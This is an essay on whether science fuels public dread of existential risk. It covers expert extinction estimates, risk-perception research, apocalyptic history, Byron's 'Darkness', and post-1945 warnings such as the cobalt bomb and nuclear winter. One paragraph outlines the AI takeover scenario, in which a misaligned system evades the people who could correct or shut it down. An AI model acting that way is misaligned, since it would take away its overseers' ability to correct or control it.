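# Public anxiety about existential and catastrophic risks, and whether science feeds it

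## What is feared, and what it would mean for science to cause the fear

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The second category includes futures in which people survive, such as a world that never recovers from a collapse, or one in which humans have permanently lost any say over what happens. A catastrophic risk is usually a risk of harm on a global scale that humanity would survive, but ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in the review *Extinction of the human species*, found no single precise definition. One proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another at a tenth of the world's population. Many researchers count extinction as the worst global catastrophe rather than as a separate category. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 and 100 million people, which makes it a global catastrophe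 by the 10-million-death threshold, but it did not permanently damage humanity's prospects.

Scientists issue many of the best-known warnings about existential and catastrophic risks, a role they took on mostly after 1945. Some critics say these warnings have made science a source of dread. The claim is hard to test in this form because it does not separate what scientists say, what people believe, how they feel and what they do.

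### Asteroids, supervolcanoes and artificial intelligence

A large asteroid would kill most of its victims far from where it struck. The blast, and the waves if it fell in the sea, would wreck a region, but the global harm would come from dust, soot from burning forests and sulphur compounds, which would spread through the upper atmosphere and dim the sun for months or years. Temperatures would drop, plants would stop growing and people would starve. The asteroid that made the Chicxulub crater in Mexico 66 million years ago was about ten kilometres wide, and it is the leading suspected cause of the dinosaurs' extinction. Whether another of that size would wipe out humanity is an open question. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites scholars who think it might and others who expect some populations to survive.

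A supervolcanic eruption would kill in a similar way. Hot gas and ash would bury the surrounding country, and sulphur dioxide would rise into the stratosphere and form a haze of fine droplets that reflects sunlight. The resulting cold would last several years and cause harvests to fail across much of the world. The standard example is Toba, in Indonesia, which erupted 74,000 years ago. Researchers once thought that Toba had nearly wiped out humanity, but more recent evidence makes this unlikely, and volcanologists remain sceptical that any single eruption could cause extinction. A supervolcano is therefore much more clearly a catastrophic risk than an existential one.

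The fear of an AI takeover rests on a chain of reasoning rather than a physical mechanism of this sort. Suppose that engineers build a system that can act on its own and outdoes people at planning and strategy across most fields, but whose goals do not quite match human ones. People who can correct the system or switch it off could then keep it from reaching those goals, so getting around them would be a useful step whatever the goals are. A system that had escaped human control might go on to reshape the environment on a large scale. People might die as a side effect, much as animals die when someone builds a dam, or they might survive but never regain control, which would still count as an existential catastrophe. Many leading researchers consider this takeover scenario highly unlikely. AI could also do global harm without a takeover, by making wars more destructive or by speeding up dangerous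 biology.

### How likely the experts think it is

The most quoted estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet, 1 in 10,000 from a supervolcanic eruption, 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, and 1 in 6 from all risks together. By these estimates, AI is about 100,000 times as likely as an asteroid or comet to cause such a catastrophe. The estimates are one philosopher's judgements. Ord means them to show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability", and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to see some guesswork in them.

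There is less guesswork in the asteroid figure than in the others. Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, which leaves a chance of roughly 1 in 120,000 that one of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century. For eruptions as large as Toba the geological record gives a much vaguer answer, one every 60,000 to 6 million years, or between 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000 per century. And in both cases the record gives only the frequency of the event. To get from there to the odds of an existential catastrophe, somebody still has to judge how many people would live through it. (There is one rough check. From the time that the genus *Homo* has already survived, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated in 2019 that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any one year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. Baum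 has objected that modern civilisation is fragile in ways that early humans were not.)

There is no historical record from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. To find out why experts disagree so widely, Field sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people who work on AI, and 111 answered. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. The least concerned respondents also knew the least about the ideas of AI safety research. Field takes this as a gap in knowledge that better explanation might close, but the causation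 could as easily run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. The two clusters were not sharply divided either, since 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, which means at least a fifth agreed with both.

Larger samples do not settle the question. In a survey ÓhÉigeartaigh cites of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad, depending on how the question was framed. Since the wording shifted the result by 13 points, these answers are opinions that are not firmly held.

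Experts on extinction in general put the chance of it happening this century at a median of 6%, according to a survey of 80 of them cited in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own surveys found medians of 5% among Americans and 15% in China. The 80 experts were taking part in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction. In it, experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, estimated long-run risks and tried to persuade one another. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes about 170 participants, 59 questions and dozens of hours of work for a typical respondent. According to the institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median superforecaster put extinction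 by 2100 at 1%, against the experts' 6%. For a catastrophe, which the organisers defined as any event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a few years, extinction included, the medians were 9% among superforecasters and 20% among experts. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Four months of argument, with money offered for persuading others, barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easy to do when no result will arrive for decades. They also found that the people most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated how much others shared their view. According to a line from the full report quoted by readers of the announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had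 attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people treat extinction as a leading moral concern. The 6% figure is useful, but it is the median of people who had mostly chosen to think about existential risk.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to the updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Newspaper readers may see this figure, Ord's 1 in 10 and the astronomers' 1 in 120,000 all presented as science, though only the astronomers' figure is based on something people have counted.

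### Risk perception, worry, anxiety and dread

Four words for the public's response also need defining. Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a danger is. A programmer may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10 and still sleep well. Worry is concern that a person states in a survey. Someone who ticks "very concerned" about nuclear war has reported worry, even if they rarely think about it otherwise. Anxiety is felt distress about a possible future harm, which researchers measure by symptoms or by its effect on daily life. For example, a student may be unable to revise for an exam because thoughts of a ruined climate keep interrupting. Dread is the feeling that a terrible outcome is coming and that nothing can control it. A man feels dread if he hears that an asteroid is on its way and feels that he can only wait for it.

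Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, compared people's ratings of how large a risk was with their ratings of how much they worried about it, and found only a weak correlation, even when both ratings concerned the same hazard. He considers rating a risk an intellectual judgement and worrying about it an emotional reaction. If he is right, a poll showing that most people think human extinction is likely would be weak evidence of how many of them worry about it.

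### Paul Slovic's dread factor

"Dread" has a second, technical sense that is easily confused with the first. It comes from attempts to explain why the public and engineers disagree about danger. Engineers usually multiply the probability of an event by the size of the harm. Most people, as Kasperson and colleagues (1988) observed, also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could kill many people at once.

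The psychologist Paul Slovic and his collaborators tried to measure this by asking volunteers to rate hazards on a set of characteristics. In a 1980 study, for example, volunteers rated 90 hazards on 18 characteristics. Many of the ratings were correlated. People tended to rate the hazards they considered fatal as uncontrollable too. The team then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings. Two dimensions accounted for most of the pattern in the ratings, and *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) made them famous. One was how new and poorly understood a hazard is. The other, which Slovic called dread risk, combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, an unfair spread of risks and benefits, and how much people said they dread the hazard. Nuclear power scored near the extreme on both. Later studies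 repeatedly found that the dread factor was the best predictor of how risky people judge a hazard to be.

A hazard's score on the dread factor is its position on a scale that researchers build from average ratings, only one of which asks about emotion. Sjöberg argued in 2006 that the factor mostly measures how severe people think the consequences would be. *Judging dread*, a doctoral thesis by Griffiths (2015), tested this with 1,838 respondents from 28 countries. Some received questions about six hazards in neutral language, and others received the same questions in emotional language. If the factor measures emotion, the emotional wording should raise the ratings. It shifted ratings of personal control and voluntary choice, but not ratings of severity, which had much more influence on how people judged the consequences. Griffiths concludes that the dread factor is primarily an unemotional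 measure of severity. The test may have been weak, since a few charged words on a questionnaire might not frighten people very much, but nothing in its results suggests that a high dread score means the public is frightened.

The averages can explain why people in general rate nuclear power as riskier than, say, bicycles, but not why one person lies awake worrying about it and a neighbour does not.

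Popular writing uses the term even more loosely. *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a Nieman Reports guide for journalists, describes the dread factor as the rule that the worse the outcome, the more afraid people are, and gives the example of being eaten alive by a shark. Any hazard that could kill everyone will score high on Slovic's factor almost by definition, because it is fatal, catastrophic and involuntary. A high "dread" score for AI may therefore show only that respondents understand what extinction is.

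### Four claims inside one charge

The charge that science has become a source of dread combines four claims: that science supplies the scenarios people fear, that people are more afraid as a result, that hearing warnings raises anxiety, and that anxiety takes the place of action. Each of the first three can be true even if the next is false.

The claim that science supplies the stories gains support if people who expect the end name climate change, engineered viruses or AI as its cause, and if those hazards appeared in scientific work before they appeared in popular fear. It loses support if most such people name God's judgement, or if their picture of the end comes from films or from wars they have lived through. The evidence is harder to interpret if an asteroid simply replaces the fire from heaven in a much older tale, because science would then have supplied the hazard but not the rest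 of the story.

A single poll cannot show that science has made people more afraid, because that is a claim about change and its cause. Researchers would have to ask comparable people the same question over many years and find that fear rose after scientific warnings, and rose most among those who heard them. Flat trends would count against the claim, as would fear that followed wars and missile tests but not scientific publications, or signs that people who lived before these warnings were just as frightened. Science can also reduce fear, as when astronomers tracked the large asteroids and gave people a reason to be less afraid of them.

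An experiment is the natural way to test whether warnings raise anxiety. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a warning or something neutral, then measure their distress, preferably again some weeks later. A lasting increase in symptoms among those who read the warning would support the claim. Finding no difference would count against it, as would a rise in perceived risk alone, since Sjöberg found that judgements of risk are only loosely connected to worry. A correlation between following news about catastrophic risks and feeling anxious would be weak evidence, because anxious people may seek out such news.

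The last claim, that anxiety displaces action, needs evidence about behaviour. It would gain support if people made anxious by a warning then donated less, wrote fewer letters to politicians or prepared less for a disaster than others did, and lose support if they did as much or more. One early result points against it. In *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* (2000), Jonathan Baron, John Hershey and Howard Kunreuther questioned 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts about a range of risks. Differences in worry largely explained why some respondents wanted more done than others. Worry in turn depended heavily on how probable people thought the harm was, which fits poorly with Sjöberg's weak correlation, though this may be only because the two studies asked different people different questions. But it takes little effort to say on a questionnaire that you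 want action, and stated worry is milder than anxiety. Worry might lead people to want a government programme even if stronger distress would stop them from reading about one.

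## How the end of the world passed from scripture to science, to 1945

The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for an unveiling, and at first it meant the disclosure of a hidden truth, whether or not that involved a disaster. The apocalypse that shaped Christian ideas of the end is the Book of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, in which a prophet named John describes a series of visions. Disasters come first. An earthquake strikes, the sun turns black, the moon turns red and the stars fall, while kings and slaves hide from the wrath of Christ. After a war between good and evil, Christ reigns with his saints for a thousand years, the "millennium" from which historians take the word "millenarian". God then judges the dead, and a new heaven and a new Earth replace the old ones. Because the destruction ends injustice and makes way for something better, a Christian who felt sure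 of salvation could look forward to it.

### Reform and violence

Medieval Christians kept looking for these events in the news of their own day. In the tenth century the monk Adso wrote of a Last World Emperor, a Christian ruler who would reign shortly before the Antichrist, and people still awaited him more than five hundred years later. When the French king Charles VIII led an army into Italy in 1494, the friar Girolamo Savonarola told Florentines that the invasion was the prelude to a holy and pure age. According to Christianity Today's *Medieval Apocalypticism* (1999), it seemed possible that Charles was the promised emperor. Savonarola combined his prophecy with a programme of moral reform, preaching against wealth and luxury. Charles lost the campaign, and Savonarola died at the stake.

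Norman Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) made a more violent side of this history famous. Cohn wrote about movements whose members expected a perfect age to begin soon on Earth. Some tried to hasten it by killing the people they thought stood in its way. He found their followers mainly among the rootless poor, such as labourers with no land or guild to support them. In one of his best-known cases, Anabaptists (Protestants who baptised only believing adults) took power in the German city of Münster in 1534. They drove out citizens who refused baptism, abolished private ownership of money and proclaimed a fellow Anabaptist king. The bishop's army retook the starving city the next year.

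More recent historians think that expecting the end was much more ordinary than this. *Apocalypse and Reform from Late Antiquity to the Middle Ages* (Palmer and Gabriele, 2019) places it at the centre of medieval society and politics. In the Nautilus interview *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, Matthew Gabriele rejects the older view that only peasants worried about doomsday while the elites knew better. Some very powerful people spread prophecies. *Prophecy, Eschatology, Global Networks, and the Crusades, from Hattin to Frederick II* (Bird) traces those that papal legates and crusade recruiters publicised between about 1187 and 1240.

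Gabriele says he has no great answer for why prophecy led to reform in some places and violence in others, but he guesses that it depended on how much a community thought people could do. Calvinists believe that God has settled everything in advance, so an approaching end might be a reason to do nothing. Catholic and Orthodox Christians left more room for human effort, and some thought they could delay the end by supporting a divinely anointed king or making the world more just. This might explain why some believers acted and others did not. It does less to explain why some became violent, since crusaders, monastic reformers and the Anabaptists of Münster all thought that God wanted their help. It probably mattered at least as much whether believers had somebody to blame for the end's delay.

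Belief in the end of the world did not necessarily cause much worry. Gabriele thinks that most medieval people believed the end was coming and got on with their lives. A peasant worried about whether the crops would fail. If Gabriele is right, a poll in medieval Europe would have found that almost everyone expected the world to end, but would have revealed very little about how they felt.

### Apocalypse and extinction

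None of these people were thinking about extinction, at least as the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan defines it. His *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020) argues that an apocalypse always has a moral. It rewards, punishes or reveals something, and value survives it in God, in an afterlife or in a renewed creation. Extinction has no moral, and nobody is there to judge humanity. Humans disappear along with everything they find meaningful, and the physical universe carries on.

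Moynihan argues that nobody could have had the second fear until a few centuries ago, because people assumed that nature always replaced whatever it lost. Plato wrote of cataclysms that had wiped out earlier peoples, but he saw them as part of an endless cycle. The Roman poet Lucretius thought that humankind would perish and eventually come into being again. After the Copernican revolution, astronomers accepted that whole planets could die, but most still supposed that the universe was full of other inhabited planets.

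In *X-Risk*, Moynihan considers existential risk a thoroughly modern idea rather than a secular version of prophecy. On this view, science did more than supply a new hazard for an old religious story.

Rikke Peters, another historian of ideas, makes a similar distinction in Science Norway's *We fear that science will wipe us out*. She says religious visions of doom include salvation, while many scientific ones leave nothing. But she thinks both give believers certainty about what will become of humanity, which can be a relief even when the news is terrible. She offers no measurements of this relief. Her view is compatible with Moynihan's distinction, which concerns the content of an idea and not its effect on the people who hold it. Moynihan sees a purpose in the thought of extinction, because he believes people can take full responsibility for humanity only once they realise that they could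 lose it for good.

### Fossils, evolution and the heat death

Fossils gave the first good evidence that species could die out. Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley suggested in the 1680s that geological upheavals had killed off ancient species, but few people agreed. When reports of enormous bones arrived from Siberia and America in the 1740s, naturalists could still suppose that the animals were alive somewhere unexplored. The French anatomist Georges Cuvier made this hard to believe by comparing the bones of mammoths with those of living elephants and showing that they came from different species. An animal as large as a mammoth could hardly have escaped notice. By 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species, which he thought repeated catastrophes had killed, and their loss implied that humans could die out too.

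Later science did not always add to the alarm. In the 1830s catastrophes fell out of favour as explanations, and scientists came to see the Earth and the cosmos as steady systems. According to Moynihan, this held back research into large-scale disasters for over a century. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) made extinction a routine part of nature, since species that compete badly die out. Four years later William King proposed that bones from the Neander valley in Germany belonged to an extinct species of human. Many readers still took evolution as a promise of progress, and worried less about human extinction than about humans degenerating into something weaker.

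The physics of heat implied a more final end. Heat flows from hot things to cold ones, and engines, weather and living bodies all depend on differences in temperature. In 1865 Rudolf Clausius gave the name "entropy" to a quantity that grows as these differences even out. He concluded that the universe is heading for a state in which no further change can happen, its "heat death". No later age could make up for the loss, so the heat death fits Moynihan's definition of extinction very well. It depressed some writers, among them Henry Adams, but it was too remote to seem pressing. A scientific theory can therefore predict the end of everything without causing much fear. A forecast that gave a date had caused far more fear half a century earlier.

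### Byron's "Darkness" and the summer of 1816

In 1816 an astronomer in Bologna predicted that the sun would go out on 18 July. Haze in the upper air had dimmed the sun enough for people to see spots on it with the naked eye, and many took the spots as a sign that it was dying. The University of Leeds' *Enduring Darkness* (2017) reports that in April the *Literary Panorama*, an English magazine, ran the headline "The End of the World! The End of the World!" The idea that sunspots affected life on Earth had some scientific standing. English Heritage recounts that in 1801 the astronomer William Herschel compared his own sunspot records with grain prices and concluded that the two were probably linked. But Herschel had associated expensive grain with a lack of spots, so his theory contradicted the belief that a spotted sun was failing.

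It is hard to know how many people were afraid. The Science Museum's *The Year Without Summer* describes riots across Europe as the day approached, troops controlling crowds in Austria, a French government pamphlet explaining that the spots were harmless, and a maidservant who reportedly killed herself. English Heritage gives the same account in almost the same words, so it adds little independent evidence. The riots are the most doubtful part. Brönnimann and Krämer (2016), in *Tambora and the “Year Without a Summer” of 1816*, discuss the riots of these years at length and attribute them to food prices. The worst riots in England and France came in 1817, long after the predicted date.

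Better evidence comes from the front page of the *Gazette de Lausanne* for 19 July 1816, which *On This Day in 1816* (Vincent, 2016) reproduces. According to the newspaper, the sunspots, the cold and the rain had become the topic of every conversation and had caused an almost universal fear that the sun would soon go out. Charles Rouy, an astronomer who gave nightly demonstrations in Paris, had added a picture and an explanation of the spots to calm people down. The article was good publicity for Rouy, so it may exaggerate the fear. Still, the report dates from that very week and describes widespread fear about the end of the world, which another astronomer had encouraged and Rouy was trying to dispel.

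The main cause of the cold summer of 1816 was Tambora, a volcano in Indonesia that had erupted in April 1815 and released 60 to 80 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere. The resulting haze stayed in the stratosphere for two to three years. European newspapers had printed extracts from an account of the eruption, but according to IFLScience's *Mount Tambora Eruption Confirmed*, no one linked it to the cold until 1913. Scientists at the time had no explanation, though some discussed reports of ice drifting in the North Atlantic. Other people blamed sunspots, a comet, lightning conductors or God.

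Lord Byron spent that summer beside Lake Geneva, in one of the worst-affected regions. In *Extreme climate, not extreme weather*, Auchmann, Brönnimann and colleagues (2012) examined Geneva's twice-daily weather records and found that afternoons were about 3.8°C colder than usual. Rain fell on 80% more days, though it was no heavier when it fell. June had no cloudless days. The summer was persistently grey, but it did not have the succession of storms that later accounts describe. On 18 July the temperature reached 16°C under an overcast sky, and the next day was warm enough for Lady Frances Shelley, an English visitor, to complain about the heat.

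Around this time Byron wrote "Darkness", a poem of about eighty lines that begins with a dream in which "the bright sun was extinguish'd". The Earth freezes. People burn palaces, huts and finally forests for light, and those who live near volcanoes are lucky because they can see. War stops for a moment, then starts again over food. In the end two enemies are the only people left alive in a great city. They meet at an altar where someone has heaped up holy objects for fuel, and blow on the ashes until a small flame appears. When they see each other's faces, they die of horror. The world that remains is "seasonless, herbless, treeless, manless, lifeless".

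In the poem, the Bologna prediction has come true, although no astronomer appears and nobody explains what has happened to the sun. The poem's cold and hunger drew on conditions around Geneva that July, when harvests were late, potatoes were rotting and the magistrates had banned white bread. Percy Shelley, who had been touring the lake with Byron, described the general distress in a letter on 17 July. Vincent thinks this hardship arguably mattered more to the poem than the prophecy did. This is uncertain because nobody knows exactly when Byron wrote it. The painter William Edward West later reported that Byron traced the poem to a day so dark that the fowls went to roost at noon, but Vincent has found no other evidence that such a day occurred. Byron made volcanoes the human race's last comfort, but he certainly did not know about Tambora, the volcano that had ruined that summer.

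Byron's "Darkness" takes the black sun from Revelation but leaves out the rest of the plot. Nobody judges the living or the dead, the survivors burn the contents of the altar, and nothing follows the end of the world. By Moynihan's distinction, the poem describes extinction, although its imagery is apocalyptic.

### From the last man to the first robots

Mary Shelley, who had spent the same summer near Byron, published *The Last Man* in 1826. A plague kills almost everyone towards the end of the twenty-first century and leaves one man wandering through empty cities. Moynihan calls the novel the first proper depiction of an existential catastrophe because animals and plants outlive humanity, whereas in Byron's "Darkness" all life dies. Neither Shelley nor Byron blamed technology for the catastrophe.

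In 1844, in reaction to Thomas Malthus's theory of overpopulation, the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky imagined an overcrowded humanity that uses up its resources and then blows itself up. In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals, with humans doing the breeding, and would one day treat people as people treat horses and dogs. His satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) is about a country whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines to prevent this. Butler was half joking, and he imagined humans losing control rather than dying en masse.

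H. G. Wells used both of the century's gloomy theories in *The Time Machine* (1895). His traveller finds that humans have degenerated into two species, one feeble and one brutish, and then travels further into the future, to a beach beneath a dying sun. In *The World Set Free*, published a few months before war broke out in 1914, atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities and the survivors set up a world government.

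After the war, such ideas spread beyond novelists. Harper (2024) gives examples in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*. In his September 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", Winston Churchill wrote that mankind now held the tools of its own extermination and wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a town. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought in 1925 that if people could ever use the forces inside the atom, only divine intervention would save them. Gabriele dates the idea of a man-made apocalypse to the 1940s and 1950s, at least two decades too late.

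People also worried about machines that weren't weapons. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a company manufactures artificial workers called robots, who revolt and kill every human but one. The play so alarmed the biologist Makoto Nishimura when it opened in Tokyo in 1923 that he set out to build a benevolent robot. It ends more hopefully than its reputation suggests, with two robots falling in love and the last man sending them out as a new Adam and Eve. Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) likewise brings humanity close to annihilation, then has new human species evolve over millions of years, eighteen in all. A century after Cuvier, writers who had given up on the Last Judgement were still reluctant to imagine an end without renewal afterwards.

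### Recurring panics, or a fear that began in 1918?

Harper, who studies the history of fears about human extinction, thinks that apocalyptic fears recur throughout human culture, and that rapid changes in science, technology and geopolitics make them spike into brief "extinction panics", which die down as people get used to the changes. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a Palladium article about failed predictions of doom, Ben Landau-Taylor claims that one kind of apocalyptic fear, the popular fear of a technological apocalypse, did not exist before the First World War.

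The 1920s fit Harper's account well. People had just lived through a world war and an influenza pandemic, and had seen what poison gas and aircraft could do. His account also covers the early nineteenth century, when new theories about fossils led educated people in England to talk about extinction. It fits the decades after 1860 less well, because there was no comparable panic even though railways, factories and electric light changed daily life at least as quickly as anything in the 1920s. William Stanley Jevons and others warned that Britain's coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end with it, but Landau-Taylor finds that this "coal question" made almost no impression on the public. Rapid change does not seem to be enough to cause panic, and perhaps a catastrophe has to come first. The fear of 1816 followed a ruined spring, visible sunspots and a prediction that gave a date,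 none of which is rapid change in Harper's sense.

Landau-Taylor's claim holds up better, mainly because it is narrow. Odoevsky, Butler and the early Wells imagined technology turning on its makers, but they show only that the idea existed. In FUTURES Podcast's *Humanity’s Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, Moynihan says that worry about self-inflicted extinction began around 1900, with a few earlier cases, and grew after the Great War. That is slightly earlier than Landau-Taylor's date, but it hardly refutes the claim. The lightning conductors are harder to reconcile with it. In 1816, some people thought that this new technology had disrupted the weather, and others expected the sun to go out, but there is no sign that anyone thought lightning conductors would end the world.

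Before 1914, science as well as religion made people fear the end of the world. An astronomer's paper on comets frightened Paris in 1773, and the later Bologna prediction also came from an astronomer. On this evidence, the public feared an end backed by science at least 140 years before it feared one caused by technology.

Both writers also rely mainly on elite sources for their claims about popular fear. Harper says that the public of the 1920s "was gripped by the conviction" that humanity might soon die out, but later in the same essay he suggests that extinction panics are elite panics, which politicians and intellectuals create. He cites a future prime minister, novelists, a biologist and a philosopher. Landau-Taylor cites a writer on mining, Stapledon and members of parliament, including the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who said in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European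 civilisation from the air. Neither quotes a factory worker or farmer, and regular opinion polling began only in the mid-1930s. The disarmament movement is better evidence of wider public concern, since it had popular support, and governments responded with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons. Harper worries that certainty about a coming catastrophe excuses people from acting, yet diplomats signed the Protocol less than a year after Churchill's essay. They may have been thinking more of the gas attacks of the last war than of human extinction.

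## Scientists' warnings since 1945 and how they fared

Bertrand Russell was writing an article about Hiroshima on 9 August 1945 when he learned that a second atomic bomb had fallen on Nagasaki. He stopped explaining how atoms split and began writing about the future. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) told readers of the Glasgow newspaper *Forward* that everyone would perish unless humanity acquired "some slight degree of common sense".

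His detailed forecast was milder than that, a collapse of civilisation but not extinction. He expected that if both sides in the next war had atomic bombs, the bombs would destroy every large city and the survivors would live in small farming communities, as people had in the Dark Ages. He wanted an international authority to control all uranium and have the sole power to make bombs, though he doubted that the United States or the Soviet Union would agree. He was right about that, and right that other countries would soon have their own bombs.

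Russell was a philosopher who had played no part in making the bomb, and hardly anyone noticed the article. He returned to its themes in a 1954 broadcast about the hydrogen bomb and in the manifesto he issued with Albert Einstein in 1955. The manifesto became famous and led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

### Szilard's bomb to kill everybody

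Leo Szilard, who had worked on the atomic bomb, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later helped to build the first reactor. On 26 February 1950, a few weeks after President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, Szilard discussed the new weapon on national radio with Hans Bethe, Harrison Brown and a third scientist. During the war, Bethe had directed theoretical physics at Los Alamos and Brown had been assistant director of the plutonium project, according to Bethe, Brown and colleagues' pamphlet of the broadcast.

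A hydrogen bomb releases large numbers of neutrons, and most elements become radioactive when they absorb neutrons. In an exchange printed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950), Szilard imagined surrounding the bomb with an element that would stay radioactive for about five years, long enough for the dust to drift around the world and settle everywhere. He calculated that 50 tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be plenty to kill everyone on Earth. He did not name the element in this exchange, but cobalt fits the description, and the weapon became known as the cobalt bomb. He worried that a country losing a war might threaten to use it and that nobody would dare to treat the threat as a bluff, although he didn't suppose that anyone would want to use it.

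Other physicists objected within days. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported their fear that exaggeration would cause public panic. They pointed out that nobody knew how much lasting radiation it takes to kill a person, that winds would not carry the dust evenly and that the amount of material required was improbably large. Some accused the alarmists of helping to frighten Americans into making concessions to Russia. That October, The Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950) described a *New York Times* article that set Szilard's claim against the doubts of another physicist, Arnold. In the student newspaper's summary, nobody could build a big enough bomb, "not right now at least".

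No government is known to have built a cobalt bomb. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor argues that fallout spreads too unevenly to cover the whole globe. Szilard's figure did assume an even layer of dust, so it is the amount of material needed under ideal conditions and a poor guide to what a real weapon would do. The idea lasted much longer in fiction. Cobalt bombs kill humanity in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), and Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is about a machine much like the one Szilard described.

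### The Doomsday Clock

The same magazine created the best-known symbol of nuclear danger. In 1947 its cover showed a clock set to seven minutes to midnight, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, later said she chose seven minutes because it looked good.

The magazine's Science and Security Board now sets the Clock every year after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. On 27 January 2026 it moved the hands forward four seconds to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). The Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that they stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement*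 (2026) explains that the board moved the hands because the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons was about to expire, three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers had threatened to escalate, and governments were doing less about climate change. The board also cited AI, which armed forces were adopting and which might help someone design a new pathogen.

The statement contains no formula for turning these reasons into seconds. The Clock is best read as a yearly report of how alarmed a group of experts is. It is not a probability, and it is hard to see what event could prove a setting wrong. It also follows danger only loosely. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 it stayed at seven minutes, because the crisis was over before the board could react. The Clock at first covered only nuclear weapons, but the board now also counts climate change, biology and AI, so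 the 1962 and 2026 settings are based on different lists of dangers.

### Nuclear winter

For almost forty years, people who feared that nuclear war would end the human race thought mostly of blast and radiation. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests would produce enormous quantities of smoke. Carl Sagan and four colleagues, known from their initials as TTAPS, then calculated how the smoke would affect the climate. Some of them had studied a 1971 dust storm on Mars that warmed the planet's upper air and cooled its surface, and they expected smoke to do the same on Earth. Sunlight would heat the soot and make it rise into the stratosphere. There is no rain there to wash it out, so it could block the sun for months or years.

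Sagan told the public in October 1983, in the Sunday magazine *Parade*, before the scientific paper came out in *Science* on 23 December. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* calls this choice very unorthodox. Sagan's *Nuclear Winter* (1983) described the team's main scenario, in which the two superpowers exploded 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on cities and industry. Daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and inland temperatures to minus 25°C, even in summer. A war of only 100 megatons, all of it on cities, was almost as bad. Sagan thought there was a real possibility of human extinction. Within weeks of the *Parade* article, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and psychologists set out to measure its effect on viewers.

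In an essay for policymakers, Sagan (1983) also argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could trigger a nuclear winter. Congress held hearings and ordered the Pentagon to review the science. According to Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, the Pentagon agreed in its 1985 report that nuclear war must be prevented but rejected any idea that fear of nuclear winter could replace deterrence. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to him and others to act, but politicians' memories of their own motives are not very good evidence, and he had many other reasons to want fewer missiles.

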